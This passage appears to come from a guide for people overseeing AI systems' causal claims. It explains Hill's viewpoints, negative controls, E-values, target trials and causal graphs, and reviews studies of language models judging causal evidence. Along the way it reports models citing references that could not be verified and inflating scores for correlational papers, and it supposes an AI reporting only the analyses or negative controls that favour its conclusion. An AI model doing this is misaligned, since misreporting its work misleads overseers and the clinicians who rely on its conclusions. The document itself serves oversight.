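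Epidemiologists can look for related evidence with a *negative control*, an outcome that the confounder could affect but the supposed cause could not. Shimonovich, Pearce and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, give the example of alcohol and tuberculosis, where overcrowding might explain the association. Alcohol does not cause head lice, but overcrowding helps them spread. If drinkers still have more head lice after adjusting for overcrowding, the adjustment has probably not worked. *Leveraging specificity for causal inference in observational studies* (2025) develops a formal test of specificity. An AI system with access to the records can run a negative control quickly, so an overseer can reasonably ask for one.

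### Timing, dose and experiment

Temporality concerns whether the supposed cause came before the effect. A diet might lead to a disease, or the early stages of the disease might change what people eat. The overseer should ask for the dates of both events, and ask whether each date is when the event happened or when someone recorded it.

A *biological gradient* is a rise in the effect as the dose rises. Among the doctors in one of Hill's studies, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers each year. The rate was 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Hill said that a causal explanation would have had to be much more complicated if light smokers had died of lung cancer more often than heavy smokers. An AI that reports a gradient should give the rate and the number of people at each dose, and the other dose groupings it tried.

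Hill used *experiment* to mean any case in which someone changes the supposed cause and others see what follows, such as whether an illness becomes less common after a factory reduces the dust in a workshop or people give up smoking. He thought this could provide the strongest support of all. The nickel refinery had changed its processes by 1923, long before anyone recognized the hazard, and no man who started work there after that year had developed nasal cancer. An overseer should ask the AI who has changed the supposed cause, what else changed at the same time, and where the results are.

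### Plausibility, coherence and analogy

A causal claim is *plausible* if it fits what biologists know about how such an effect could occur. Hill thought plausibility helpful but was convinced that "we cannot demand" it, because biological knowledge changes. Body lice spread typhus, but a 19th-century prize essay that Hill quoted ridiculed the idea that a passenger on an emigrant ship could have caught it from the vermin on sick people's bodies.

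*Coherence* means that a causal conclusion does not seriously conflict with known facts about the disease. The conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer fitted the rise in both smoking and the disease, and the difference in death rates between men and women. Hill did not count missing laboratory evidence as a conflict. For example, arsenic causes skin cancer in people, but at that time nobody had produced the effect in another animal.

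*Analogy* is resemblance to an established case. Doctors knew that the drug thalidomide and the rubella virus could harm a fetus, so Hill thought they would accept weaker evidence of harm from another drug or virus in pregnancy.

When an AI makes a causal claim, an overseer can ask which experiment established each step of the mechanism, which known facts would be surprising if the claim were true, and which similar suspected causes turned out to be harmless.

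### A harmless drug that passes seven viewpoints

The hospital drug from the earlier example does nothing, but patients on it had bad outcomes twice as often as the rest because doctors gave it mainly to severe cases. Suppose an AI ignores severity in its analysis and reports that the drug doubles the risk of a bad outcome. Suppose also that doctors at other hospitals prescribe the drug the same way, and that sicker patients get higher doses. Of the 500 patients on the drug, half took a low dose and half a high dose. Severe cases made up 60% of the low-dose group and all of the high-dose group.

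| Viewpoint | Does the claim pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Yes, modestly | The risk is twice as high |
| Consistency | Yes | Other hospitals find the same association |
| Specificity | No, if someone runs a negative control | Patients on the drug also differ in ways the drug cannot explain |
| Temporality | Yes | The prescription comes before the outcome |
| Gradient | Yes | The rates are 15% with no drug, 25% on a low dose and 35% on a high dose |
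| Plausibility | Yes | Many drugs have harmful side effects |
| Coherence | Yes | No known fact about the drug conflicts with the claim |
| Experiment | No | In a large randomized trial, both groups would come out near 22.5% |
| Analogy | Yes | Other drugs have harmed patients |

The gradient is a perfectly straight line, and it comes entirely from how doctors chose the doses. The association is also weak enough for severity to explain all of it. Severe cases are four times as common among patients on the drug as among the others, and severity multiplies the risk by 3.5. Both ratios exceed the E-value of 3.4.

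Arrival by ambulance would make a good negative control. If 60% of severe cases and 10% of mild cases came by ambulance, 50% of the patients on the drug and 20% of the others did too. A drug that doctors prescribe in the hospital cannot cause an earlier ambulance ride, so the two groups must differ in some other way.

A harmful drug could pass the same seven viewpoints. In the earlier variation, where the drug itself made mild cases severe, similar shares of both groups would have come by ambulance, and a trial would have revealed the harm. Only the negative control and the trial distinguish the two drugs. An overseer who counted passes would give the harmless drug seven out of nine. *Hill's Considerations Are Not Causal Criteria* (2025) calls this kind of scoring a misuse of the list.

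A significance test would not help either. If the drug and the outcome were unrelated in the records, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in ten million tries. The test correctly rules out chance, but severity produces the gap. Hill warned that beyond showing what chance can do, such tests "contribute nothing" to proving a causal hypothesis. In 1930 he published 36 tables on illness in Lancashire cotton mills, apparently without any significance tests. Workers in the dustiest room had more than three times as much respiratory illness as other workers in the same mills, and no more illness of other kinds. Hill also complained that impressive statistics distract readers from problems such as the loss of 20% of the patients from a study. He added that people too often conclude "no difference" from "no significant difference".

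AI systems make it easy to run many tests. *Comparing Observational Exposure-Phenotype Correlations With Large Language Model Predictions*, by Patel, Manrai and colleagues, reports 115,056 correlations between exposures, such as chemicals and foods, and traits of 80,000 American adults. If none of these associations were real, about 5,750 would still pass the usual 5% threshold. Researchers can set a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests, as Patel and colleagues did. But the association between the harmless drug and the bad outcome would pass even a threshold strict enough for 115,056 tests.

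### Evidence that a language model can write for itself

In 1965, Hill was judging claims people made. Some of his viewpoints arguably deserve less weight when a language model makes the claim. This is an argument, not an experimental result, though some experiments are relevant to it.

Satisfying a viewpoint is useful evidence only if real causes do so more often than false ones. Suppose that one suspected cause in ten is real, and that a specialist can find a convincing mechanism for 80% of the real causes and 20% of the false ones. Finding one raises the chance that the cause is real from 10% to about 31%. Now suppose that a language model can write a convincing mechanism for 95% of the real causes and 90% of the false ones. Its mechanism raises the chance only to 10.5%. These figures are invented, but models write fluent explanations for almost any pair of things, which makes their explanations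 weaker evidence that a cause is real.

Researchers sometimes ask models to judge plausibility alone. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model only variable names and has it judge whether one variable could plausibly cause the other. The model is instructed to be conservative and not to treat association as causation. A "yes" may reflect real scientific knowledge, but it cannot be based on the dataset.

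Patel and colleagues asked an OpenAI model to act as an epidemiologist and predict the direction, size and statistical significance of 1,500 of their correlations. The model rated the evidence as high for only 23 pairs, and its explanations for these were mostly about mechanisms. It predicted the right direction for 73% of them. This shows some knowledge of which way associations ran in a survey, but the direction of an association does not establish a cause. The researchers could not verify 41% of the references the model cited.

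An overseer can test how much weight a model's proposed mechanism deserves by opening a new conversation and asking the same model to explain why the drug *protects* patients. If the second explanation is as convincing as the first, neither should count for much. A model trained on a large literature may still describe a real mechanism that the overseer has never heard of. The evidence is then the experiment behind the mechanism, so the overseer should find and read the paper. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Causal Research in Epidemiology* (Matthay, Neill and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests using models for a first pass through the literature, which the investigator then verifies.

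Analogies are easy for a model to produce for the same reason. A model that has read about thalidomide and many other drug disasters can nearly always find a precedent for harm, and it can also find precedents for false alarms if asked.

A judgment of coherence depends on how hard someone has looked for conflicts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested this on a small scale by asking four models to find contradictions within research papers. Given the full papers, no model found more than one of the 13 contradictions a human reader had found, although some found others the reader had missed. Three of the models found between 9 and 12 when shown only the relevant passages. A model's statement that nothing conflicts with its conclusion is therefore weak evidence if the model has only skimmed a long document. The overseer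 will learn more by giving the model the specific results most likely to conflict with the conclusion.

Consistency loses the most value as evidence when the "replications" are repeated answers from a single model. The same researchers asked GPT-5 eight questions thirty times about each of two papers, and 92% of its answers were stable. This result is informative about GPT-5, but the thirty runs contain no more evidence about the disease than one run.

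Different models are not fully independent either, because their developers train them on many of the same texts. Suppose three judges are each right about causal claims 70% of the time, and half of all such claims are true. If the judges are independent and all call a claim true, the chance that it is true is about 93%. If all three took their view from the same textbook, the chance is 70%, the same as with one judge. The four models' long answers overlapped with one another more than the experts' answers did, perhaps partly because the models wrote more. On multiple-choice questions and ratings, the models agreed with one another no more than the experts did.

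Such agreement can come from shared training texts. In *Causal reasoning about epidemiological associations in conversational AI*, Cox (2023) questioned ChatGPT about fine particles in the air. It first answered that their effect on death rates was "well-established". Cox attributed this answer to patterns of argument in ChatGPT's training texts. Another model trained on those texts would add little evidence by repeating the answer, whether or not it was right.

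Disagreement among answers is more informative than agreement. Huntington-Klein and Murray found that models changed their judgments about confounders when the researchers reordered the multiple-choice options. The order of the options has nothing to do with heart disease, so an overseer has good reason to disregard an answer that depends on it.

Temporality, gradient and experiment remain more useful because they rest on data the overseer can inspect. A model can misreport a date or choose dose groups that happen to form a neat line, but the overseer can open the records and recount. The overseer can check strength and negative controls in the same way. Real data can still mislead, as the harmless drug's gradient does.

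### Models as judges of causal evidence

An overseer might also ask a model to apply the viewpoints to other people's research. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* mainly tested this, using 24 papers on whether a virus resembling mouse mammary tumor virus causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists from a group of seven judged each paper without seeing the models' answers. The specialists and models used ten criteria adapted from *A landscape review with novel criteria to evaluate microbial drivers for cancer* (van Dorsten and Breiman, 2025). Several are close to Hill's, including timing, dose-response, experiment and plausibility. A paper gained a point for each criterion it supported and lost one for each it refuted.

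GPT-5 gave total scores much like the specialists', mostly between 0 and 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash were far more lenient. One of the papers found a correlation in public data between changes in mouse populations and breast cancer rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 8 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave it 10. They credited the paper with evidence on timing, dose-response and prevention, which a correlation of this kind cannot supply. The researchers concluded that the models had understood the paper but had stretched the criteria to fit it.

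When asked about a study's limitations, all four models tended to repeat the same few points, and they mentioned possible errors and missing information less often than the specialists did. This weakness matters because Hill's list mainly helps people find other explanations. However, the models sometimes noticed an important limitation that every specialist had missed.

The test also could not show whether models that agreed with the specialists were right, because nobody has established whether this virus causes cancer in people. The researchers picked it partly for that reason. The three specialists each gave a different total score to 7 of the 24 papers. The models date from 2025. A hospital that wanted to use a current one could run the same kind of test and include a few papers that contain only correlations, to see whether the model scores them too high.

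Whoever builds such a judge also decides how strict it is. Cox later developed an AI assistant that reviews causal reasoning in epidemiological papers. The American Chemistry Council's *artificial intelligence technologies to develop a causal research assistant* presents the project as a way to separate facts and data from assumptions and judgments. The council represents chemical manufacturers, who can benefit when reviewers demand more proof that a chemical does harm. The assistant's criticisms may still be right, but an overseer should check whether it is equally strict with papers that report no harm.

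Other researchers have asked models about causation in single patients, which is a harder, counterfactual question. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* describes a study by Abate and colleagues of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, in which ChatGPT agreed with human experts 71% of the time and Gemini 53%. In another case, a patient developed a severe skin reaction after taking two tuberculosis drugs. Experts rated both drugs as "probable" causes, and ChatGPT similarly reported a "strong likelihood" of a causal relationship. However, ChatGPT gave no clear causal analysis for a doctor to examine, and it greatly overestimated the reaction's severity scores.

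## Objections to Hill's viewpoints, and stricter tests

The harmless drug passed seven of Hill's nine viewpoints, which shows how easily a false causal claim can satisfy most of the list. Epidemiologists have known about this problem for decades and disagree about how to address it. Some think checklists impair judgment, while others defend Hill's list as an aid to it. Researchers have developed stricter tests, and an overseer can ask an AI system to run most of them.

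### Counterexamples

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, found exceptions to all of Hill's viewpoints except temporality. Down syndrome, for example, is more common among later-born children because their mothers tend to be older, and the risk depends on the mother's age. Birth rank does not cause Down syndrome, but the association is strong and the risk rises steadily with birth rank, so the false causal claim passes on both strength and gradient.

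True causes can also fail some of Hill's viewpoints. Doctors once gave pregnant women the synthetic estrogen DES, which caused a rare vaginal cancer in some of their daughters. The risk did not rise with the dose, possibly because even the lowest dose produced the full effect. A blood transfusion can cause HIV infection, but only if the blood contains the virus, so studies in different places may find very different risks.

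Experiments can mislead too. Suppose someone believes swamp gas causes malaria, drains the swamps in some areas but not others, and finds that malaria falls only where the swamps are gone. The prediction was right but the explanation was wrong, because mosquitoes carry the disease. An official can rely on this result to decide whether to drain more swamps, but not to decide whether to seal houses against gas.

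Even temporality applies only case by case. If some patients fell ill before taking a drug, the drug did not cause their illness, but it may still have caused illness in other patients.

Rothman and Greenland explain many of these exceptions by pointing out that most causes of disease need other factors to be present, just as a light switch turns on a lamp only if there is also power, sound wiring and a working bulb. The strength of an association therefore depends on how common those other factors are. Suppose 10% of patients have a bad outcome without a drug, and the drug raises this to 30% in people with a particular gene and affects nobody else. In a hospital where half of the patients have the gene, the drug doubles the overall risk, from 10% to 20%. In a hospital where 2% have it, the risk rises only from 10% to 10.4%. An AI that analyzed the two hospitals' records might report a strong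 cause in one and nothing in the other, although the drug works the same way in both.

For the same reason, the shares of a disease attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%. In a made-up example from the paper, the yearly rate of head and neck cancer per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 4 among those who only smoke, 3 among those who only drink, and 12 among those who do both. If the people who do both had never smoked, their rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cancers. If they had never drunk alcohol, it would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 67%. These shares overlap because some cancers needed both causes. An overseer who reads that smoking caused 75% of a group's cancers should not conclude that all other causes together account for only 25%.

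Hill would have accepted much of this criticism, since he said that none of his viewpoints was essential. Rothman and Greenland suggest looking for observations that rival explanations predict differently. For example, women who took replacement estrogen had a considerably higher risk of cancer of the lining of the womb. Horwitz and Feinstein suggested that estrogen merely caused bleeding, which sent women to a doctor, who then found cancers that would otherwise have been found later. If so, the risk should have been highest among women who had taken estrogen only briefly, because the bleeding tends to start early. But the association was equally strong among long-term users, so early detection could explain only a small fraction of the cases. Equal risks do not fit the simplest causal theory very well either, since it predicted more cancer with longer use. An overseer can ask an AI for the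 best rival to its explanation and a result that would distinguish the two, and then look for that result.

### No rule for scoring

Phillips and Goodman (2006), in *Causal criteria and counterfactuals; nothing more (or less) than scientific common sense*, think that there is no definite way to tell whether a claim satisfies each of Hill's viewpoints. Researchers can invent a biological story for almost any association, and nobody has said how absurd the story must be before the claim fails on plausibility. Nor is there a rule for combining the nine judgments into a conclusion about causation. Phillips and Goodman therefore find the usual criticism, that the viewpoints are neither necessary nor sufficient for causation, too generous, because it assumes that researchers can tell whether a claim satisfies them.

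The choice of rule can decide the result. Suppose that one claim passes on strength, consistency, gradient and analogy, while another passes only on experiment, thanks to a large randomized trial. Counting passes favors the first claim by four to one, but most epidemiologists would trust the second more. The viewpoints also overlap. Dekkers (2019) points out in *The long and winding road to causality* that experimental evidence makes a claim seem more plausible. A simple count may therefore credit one finding twice. Dekkers also cites a study in which epidemiologists disagreed about whether an association was causal and gave different reasons for their judgments.

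Two years earlier, Phillips and Goodman wrote in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* that they knew of no study testing whether causal conclusions based on such lists hold up better than others. Hill did not intend his list as a checklist, but he bears some responsibility for how people use it, since he repeated it in his textbooks until his death without adding any argument that it works.

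Phillips and Goodman still value Hill's list as a lesson in common sense. Researchers who claim to be the first to show that something causes a disease, contrary to many earlier studies, should usually add that the finding is probably wrong. Phillips and Goodman also complain that researchers often run many versions of an analysis and report the most dramatic result. An AI system can run hundreds of versions in an afternoon, so an overseer should ask how many it ran and see the full range of results.

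### Asking what each viewpoint predicts

In *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, Höfler (2005) recommends starting with the counterfactual comparison behind a causal claim, between the same people with and without a treatment. Once we have stated that comparison clearly, we can work out what each of Hill's viewpoints should lead us to expect.

For example, inconsistent results can support a causal claim if someone predicted the inconsistency. If a drug causes harm and two hospitals use different doses, their results should differ, so identical results might be a reason for suspicion. Phillips and Goodman similarly argue that if something causes a cancer, its association with laboratory-confirmed cancers should usually be stronger than its association with a less accurate record of who had the disease.

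Höfler also suggests that researchers test appeals to plausibility by asking themselves whether they would have given biological knowledge less weight if the data had contradicted it. Explaining a result after seeing it is easy, so a correct prediction is much more convincing. An overseer can apply this to a language model by describing the drug and the patients, but not the results, and asking it to predict which patients the drug would harm, after how long, and at what doses. If the results are already in the conversation, the overseer can start a new one.

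Höfler's main conclusion is that most of the viewpoints help only when the causes at work are few and well understood. For example, a gradient across six doses involves five comparisons with the lowest dose, and bias can distort any of them. If an analyst has a 90% chance of getting each comparison right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all five right is 59%. Höfler writes that in a very complicated system, deciding whether to apply a viewpoint may be little better than tossing a coin.

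Phillips and Goodman say this may be the best one-sentence assessment of causal criteria anyone has made, but they doubt that counterfactuals add much. They argue that a counterfactual comparison only defines what a cause is and doesn't show whether something is one, just as the definition of an airplane doesn't show whether a particular one can fly. In *Getting causal considerations back on the right track*, Höfler (2006) replies that people can use a definition to work out which questions to ask. Höfler compares the viewpoint of strength to looking for the highest peak in fog by always walking up the steepest slope. This rule works well on a single mountain but often fails in a range with many peaks.

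The definition is more useful to an overseer than Phillips and Goodman allow. "The drug doubles the risk" could be a comparison with no drug, a rival drug or a lower dose, and each comparison requires different evidence. The overseer should establish which comparison is meant before considering any of Hill's viewpoints.

### Causal claims on probation

Ward (2009), in *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, argues that Hill's viewpoints cannot deductively prove a causal conclusion, since a claim might satisfy all nine and still be false. Ward also denies that they provide a strong inductive argument, because nobody has shown that claims that satisfy the viewpoints are probably true.

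Comparing two claims does not solve the problem. Suppose researchers have evidence on six viewpoints for one suspected cause and five for another, and the two sets only partly overlap. They can compare the causes fairly only on the viewpoints the sets share. A lack of evidence on dose, for instance, does not mean that there is no dose-response gradient. There is therefore good reason to distrust an AI that gives a low score to a claim nobody has studied much.

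Ward thinks the viewpoints support an *inference to the best explanation*. They can show that a cause, if real, would explain the facts better than the alternatives. This justifies testing the causal claim, which Ward describes as "on probation" until it is tested. On this view, an AI report that carefully discusses all nine viewpoints justifies investigating its causal claim further, but doesn't establish that the claim is true.

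Ward nevertheless rejects two more drastic responses. The first is to stop talking about causes, as the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed in 1912. But people need causal knowledge to choose actions that work. Smoking and lung cancer are correlated, for example, but taking a cancer drug will not help anyone quit smoking. The second is to accept causal claims only from randomized trials. That would exclude most of the evidence in the social sciences and much of it in medicine, and trials have their own problems.

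### The Zika case

Dekkers defends the viewpoints with a case where people had to draw a conclusion from poor evidence. In 2015 an epidemic of the Zika virus coincided with a rise in microcephaly, in which babies are born with unusually small heads. Both the infection and the condition were normally rare, which made coincidence less likely. But scientists had never shown that any virus in Zika's family caused birth defects.

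A group of experts used Hill's viewpoints and a second, partly overlapping list to assess whether the Zika virus caused the birth defects. Nobody had experimental evidence or knew whether a higher dose of the virus meant a higher risk, but the claim satisfied most of the other viewpoints, and the experts concluded that it was true. Dekkers doubts that a more formal method would have helped. Researchers did not know when most of the women had caught the virus, and infections differed in length and severity, so the data would not have matched any trial they could have described.

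This is a good argument for keeping the viewpoints when the evidence comes from many different kinds of study and a decision cannot be delayed. But it is one success, chosen in hindsight, and does not show how often the same method leads experts to a wrong answer. The verdict also did not settle how large the risk was or how to reduce it.

Olsen and Jensen had proposed adding a viewpoint about consequences, meaning what people could or should do if the association were causal. Replying to them, Dekkers agrees that consequences should influence research priorities and how much certainty an action requires, but denies that they are evidence of a cause. Zika would have caused the same birth defects even if doctors had been unable to do anything about it. An overseer should likewise separate an AI's estimate of how likely an association is to be causal from the AI's view of what to do.

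Dekkers ends by asking how people should judge causality when AI provides the data, the analysis and perhaps the conclusions. The tests below are a partial answer, because an overseer can check their results without trusting the AI's judgment.

### Describe the trial

The overseer can begin by asking the AI to describe the randomized trial that would answer its question. Epidemiologists call this a *target trial*. The description should state who could join, what each group would receive, when follow-up would start, and which outcome the researchers would count. The AI can then explain how its analysis imitates each part of the trial. The statistician Donald Rubin, quoted by Ward, suggested thinking of an observational study as a "broken randomized experiment" that the analyst must repair as well as possible.

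This simple exercise can expose serious mistakes. Suppose that doctors start giving a useless drug on the third day of a hospital stay. Of 1,000 patients, 100 die during the first two days. The doctors give the drug to a random half of the 900 survivors, and 10% of both halves die later. An AI that compares everyone who took the drug with everyone who did not will find this:

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
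|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 450 | 45 | 10% |
| Did not take the drug | 550 | 145 | 26% |

The drug seems to prevent more than half of all deaths, but only because patients who died early never had a chance to take it. In the target trial, researchers would assign the drug on the third day and follow only patients who were still alive. Both groups would then have a death rate of 10%. Adjusting for severity on arrival might not remove the error, because it comes from when the AI started counting.

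Sometimes the AI cannot describe a sensible trial, for example when the claim is about the effects of a person's age. A causal claim about such a factor may still mean something, but the overseer should ask what change it refers to.

### Draw the causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each factor to the factors it directly influences. For the harmless drug, arrows run from severity to the drug and to the bad outcome, so the analyst should adjust for severity. For the harmful drug, the first arrow runs from the drug to severity instead, so the analyst should not adjust for severity.

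An analyst who adjusts for every available factor can also create an association between unrelated things. Suppose that half of 1,000 people take a drug, half have kidney disease, and the two are unrelated, so there are 250 people in each of the four combinations. The drug and the disease each always cause dizziness, and nothing else does. Of the 500 dizzy people on the drug, 250 have kidney disease. All 250 dizzy people who are not on the drug have it. An AI that compares only dizzy people will conclude that the drug halves the risk of kidney disease, although it has no effect on it.

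When the overseer has the graph, the missing arrows deserve the most attention. If there is no arrow from a patient's income to the drug, the AI is assuming that income does not directly influence who gets it. A pharmacist may know this is false. The overseer can ask the AI to list its most important missing arrows, with a reason for each, and show the list to someone who works on the ward.

Programs that draw graphs from data need causal assumptions too, as the statistician David Freedman objected in a passage that Ward quotes. An overseer should ask for those assumptions even if a program drew all the arrows.

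### Check an outcome the cause could not affect

The ambulance rides in the earlier example were a negative control. Höfler describes another, from the epidemiologist Noel Weiss. Cyclists who wear helmets might have fewer head injuries because helmets work or because careful riders tend to wear them. Helmets cannot protect legs, so if helmet wearers also have fewer leg injuries, carefulness probably explains at least part of the difference in head injuries.

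A negative control can sometimes show how much of an association remains after accounting for confounding. Suppose helmet wearers have half as many head injuries as other riders and 80% as many leg injuries, which helmets don't prevent. If carefulness prevents the same share of both kinds of injury, carefulness alone would give wearers 80% as many head injuries as other riders. Helmets would then account for the drop from 80% to 50%, which means they prevent 37.5% of head injuries rather than 50%. This estimate would be wrong if carefulness affected the two kinds of injury differently. Careful riders might avoid fast roads, for instance, where head injuries are especially common.

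Finding no association with the negative control is reassuring only if the suspected confounder would have produced one. Eye color would be useless as a control for the hospital drug because severity does not affect it. The sample must also be large enough to reveal an association. An AI could run dozens of negative controls and report only those that favor its conclusion, so the overseer should choose one or two before seeing any results.

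The causal graph helps in choosing a negative control. Höfler explains that an outcome may be related to the supposed cause because it is a step on the way to the effect or a consequence of the effect. For example, a hospital should not use kidney tests as a negative control for a drug that might cause kidney failure.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

An analyst cannot adjust for a confounder that nobody measured, but can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the association. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe a confounder's strength with two ratios. For severity in the drug example, they are 4, because severe cases are four times as common among patients on the drug, and 3.5, because severe cases have 3.5 times the risk of a bad outcome. If *a* and *b* are the two ratios, the confounder can inflate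 the observed risk ratio by at most

B = ab / (a + b − 1)

For severity, B is 14/6.5, or 2.15. The observed risk ratio is 2, so severity is strong enough to explain all of it.

B is an upper limit on how much a confounder could inflate the risk ratio. Severity would inflate it by a factor of 2.15 if all of the patients on the drug and a quarter of the others were severe cases. With the actual figures of 80% and 20%, it inflates the risk ratio by a factor of 2. If only 4% of the patients on the drug and 1% of the others were severe, both ratios used to calculate B would be the same, but severity would inflate the risk ratio by only about 7%. An analyst who knows how common the confounder is can therefore estimate the inflation more closely than B does.

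The E-value comes from the same formula. To find the weakest confounder that could explain a risk ratio R when both of its ratios are equal, set *a* and *b* to E and B to R:

- R = E² / (2E − 1)
- E² − 2RE + R = 0
- E = R + √(R(R − 1))

When R is 2, E is 2 + √2, or 3.41. A confounder that multiplied the risk of a bad outcome by only 2.5 would have to be at least six times as common among patients on the drug.

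VanderWeele and Ding apply the method to a Brazilian study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk. The researchers had adjusted for family income, the mother's education and several other factors, but not for smoking. If smoking quadrupled the risk of death and were twice as common among mothers who used formula, B would be 1.6, and the true risk ratio would still be at least 3.9/1.6, or about 2.4. To explain the whole association, a confounder would need both ratios to be about 7.2. However, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio begins at 1.8, which has an E-value of only 3.0, so the overseer should ask for the E-values of both the estimate and the confidence limit.

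The E-value measures something different from statistical significance. In another study, breastfed children had 0.80 times the usual risk of leukemia, with a p-value below 0.001. To calculate the E-value for a ratio below 1, the analyst first inverts the ratio, which here gives 1.25 and an E-value of 1.8. Mothers who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a higher p-value of 0.006 but also a higher E-value of 3.4. The evidence of an association was stronger for leukemia, but a hidden confounder could more easily explain that association.

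The method is also useful when an AI reports that something is safe. A study of antidepressants in pregnancy found a risk ratio of 1.06 for heart defects in babies, with a confidence interval that included 1. VanderWeele and Ding calculate that a confounder with both ratios equal to 1.5 could hide a true risk ratio of 1.20. The result should not fully reassure an overseer worried about a 20% increase in risk.

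VanderWeele and Ding propose no minimum E-value, but they note that confounders that double or triple the likelihood of both the treatment and the outcome are uncommon in medicine and the social sciences. By that comparison, the harmless drug's E-value would look fairly reassuring, even though severity explains the whole association. Strong confounding is a particular danger in drug studies because doctors choose treatments according to how ill people are. An E-value is more informative if the analyst has already adjusted for the obvious confounders. It does not account for selection effects, inaccurate records, or unreported analyses.

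*Simple yet sharp sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding* (Peña, 2022) presents a method that can narrow these limits on the true effect.

### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's reply

The reasoning behind the E-value goes back to a dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, the statistician who had pioneered randomized experiments, doubted that it did. He suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop the disease. As evidence he pointed out that identical twins had more similar smoking habits than fraternal twins. Researchers could not adjust for an unknown gene or randomly assign people to decades of smoking.

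The statistician Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues replied in 1959, as *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* recounts. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues calculated that if smoking had no effect, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

Suppose that only people with the gene get lung cancer. Smokers can then have nine times the risk of non-smokers only if the gene is nine times as common among them. If people without the gene sometimes get lung cancer too, the ratio must be even larger. So if 10% of non-smokers had the gene, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it. If 5% of non-smokers and 80% of smokers had it, the gene would have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by about 24. Cornfield and his colleagues argued, much as Hill later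 would, that nobody had found any factor this closely linked to smoking.

The formula for B gives the same condition. B can never be larger than either of the two ratios, so both ratios must be at least nine to explain a ninefold risk. Ding and VanderWeele add in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the larger ratio must pass a higher threshold, called the E-value. VanderWeele and Ding calculate the E-value for a study of 187,783 men, in which about 0.50% of regular smokers and 0.05% of the others died of lung cancer. It is 20.9, or 15.9 for the end of the confidence interval closest to no effect.

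This argument did not rule out Fisher's gene. His twin data were some evidence that genes influence smoking, but a modest influence could not explain such a large difference in cancer rates. After Cornfield's reply, it was no longer enough to say that a confounder might exist. An overseer can apply the same standard when an AI system dismisses an association as "probably due to confounding", by asking which confounder could be responsible and how large the two ratios would have to be.

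### Language models as assistants

*Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* tested four models on this work. The researchers gave each model 11 results from four published studies, on smoking and lung disease, weight and back pain, treatments for Alzheimer's disease, and industrial pollutants and high blood pressure. They also listed the factors that the original researchers had adjusted for, but did not provide the E-value formula. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values correctly. DeepSeek V3 was wrong by up to 0.23.

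The models were also asked whether hidden confounding explained each result, and had to answer "unlikely", "possibly" or "highly likely". DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time, so an overseer would learn nothing from its answers. The other three generally gave more skeptical answers when the E-value was lower. All four models agreed on only 5 of the 11 results. On the association between smoking and lung disease, with a risk ratio of 2.13 and an E-value of 3.7, ChatGPT and Claude judged confounding unlikely, while Gemini and DeepSeek thought it possible. A confounder as strong as severity in the drug example would be just strong enough to explain a ratio of that size, so the right answer depends on whether such a confounder exists.

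These judgments are hard to evaluate. The researchers planned to use the original studies' conclusions as the correct answers, but the smoking study's single reassuring conclusion covered three associations of different strengths. The models were more cautious about the two weaker ones, and the researchers counted this in the models' favor. That seems reasonable, but a model could produce the same pattern by considering only the strength of each association.

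Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini all suggested how advanced the disease was as a hidden confounder for the Alzheimer's treatments. This is an obvious concern because it may affect both which drugs doctors prescribe and how long patients live. ChatGPT suggested diet, sleep and stress instead. The researchers considered all of the suggestions plausible but did not compare them with a list from independent experts. Models have improved since this test, and the arithmetic is now the easy part. An overseer should still ask a doctor who treats such patients what influences the choice of drug.

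### Randomize where possible

A randomized trial deals with confounders that nobody has thought of, including any gene like Fisher's, but Ward explains that it works reliably only with large groups. If researchers randomly divide 20 patients, half of them severe cases, into two groups of ten, there is about an 18% chance that one group will get at least seven of the severe cases. With 1,000 patients, the chance of such an uneven split is practically zero. When an AI cites a trial, the overseer should ask how many people took part and how many dropped out of each group, since the dropout rates may differ.

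A trial's result can also be correct for its participants but not for other patients. Ward cites a review of antipsychotic drug trials that found that only 632 of an estimated 36,000 people with schizophrenia would have met the basic entry requirements. The effect on the other 98% might be larger or smaller. Rothman and Greenland add that trials sometimes contradict one another, so even a good one is not proof.

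Trials are expensive, and some would be unethical. But many things AI systems report on, such as software settings and the wording of reminder letters, are cheap and safe to randomize, and some AI agents can run such experiments themselves. A hospital could also randomize the drug in the example, but only among patients whose doctors are unsure whether to prescribe it. If doctors insisted on treating every severe case, the trial would include only mild cases, and its result might not apply to the patients who usually get the drug.

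## How well language models answer causal questions

An overseer who knew how often a language model answers causal questions correctly could more easily decide how much to check each answer. Researchers have tried to measure this with tests that give the model all the evidence it needs, which is easier than investigating a cause from scratch. Scores on one popular test have risen steeply since 2023. However, a program that cannot reason about causes scores nearly as well on that test, and models still make many mistakes on tests designed to expose particular ones.

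### Two early tests

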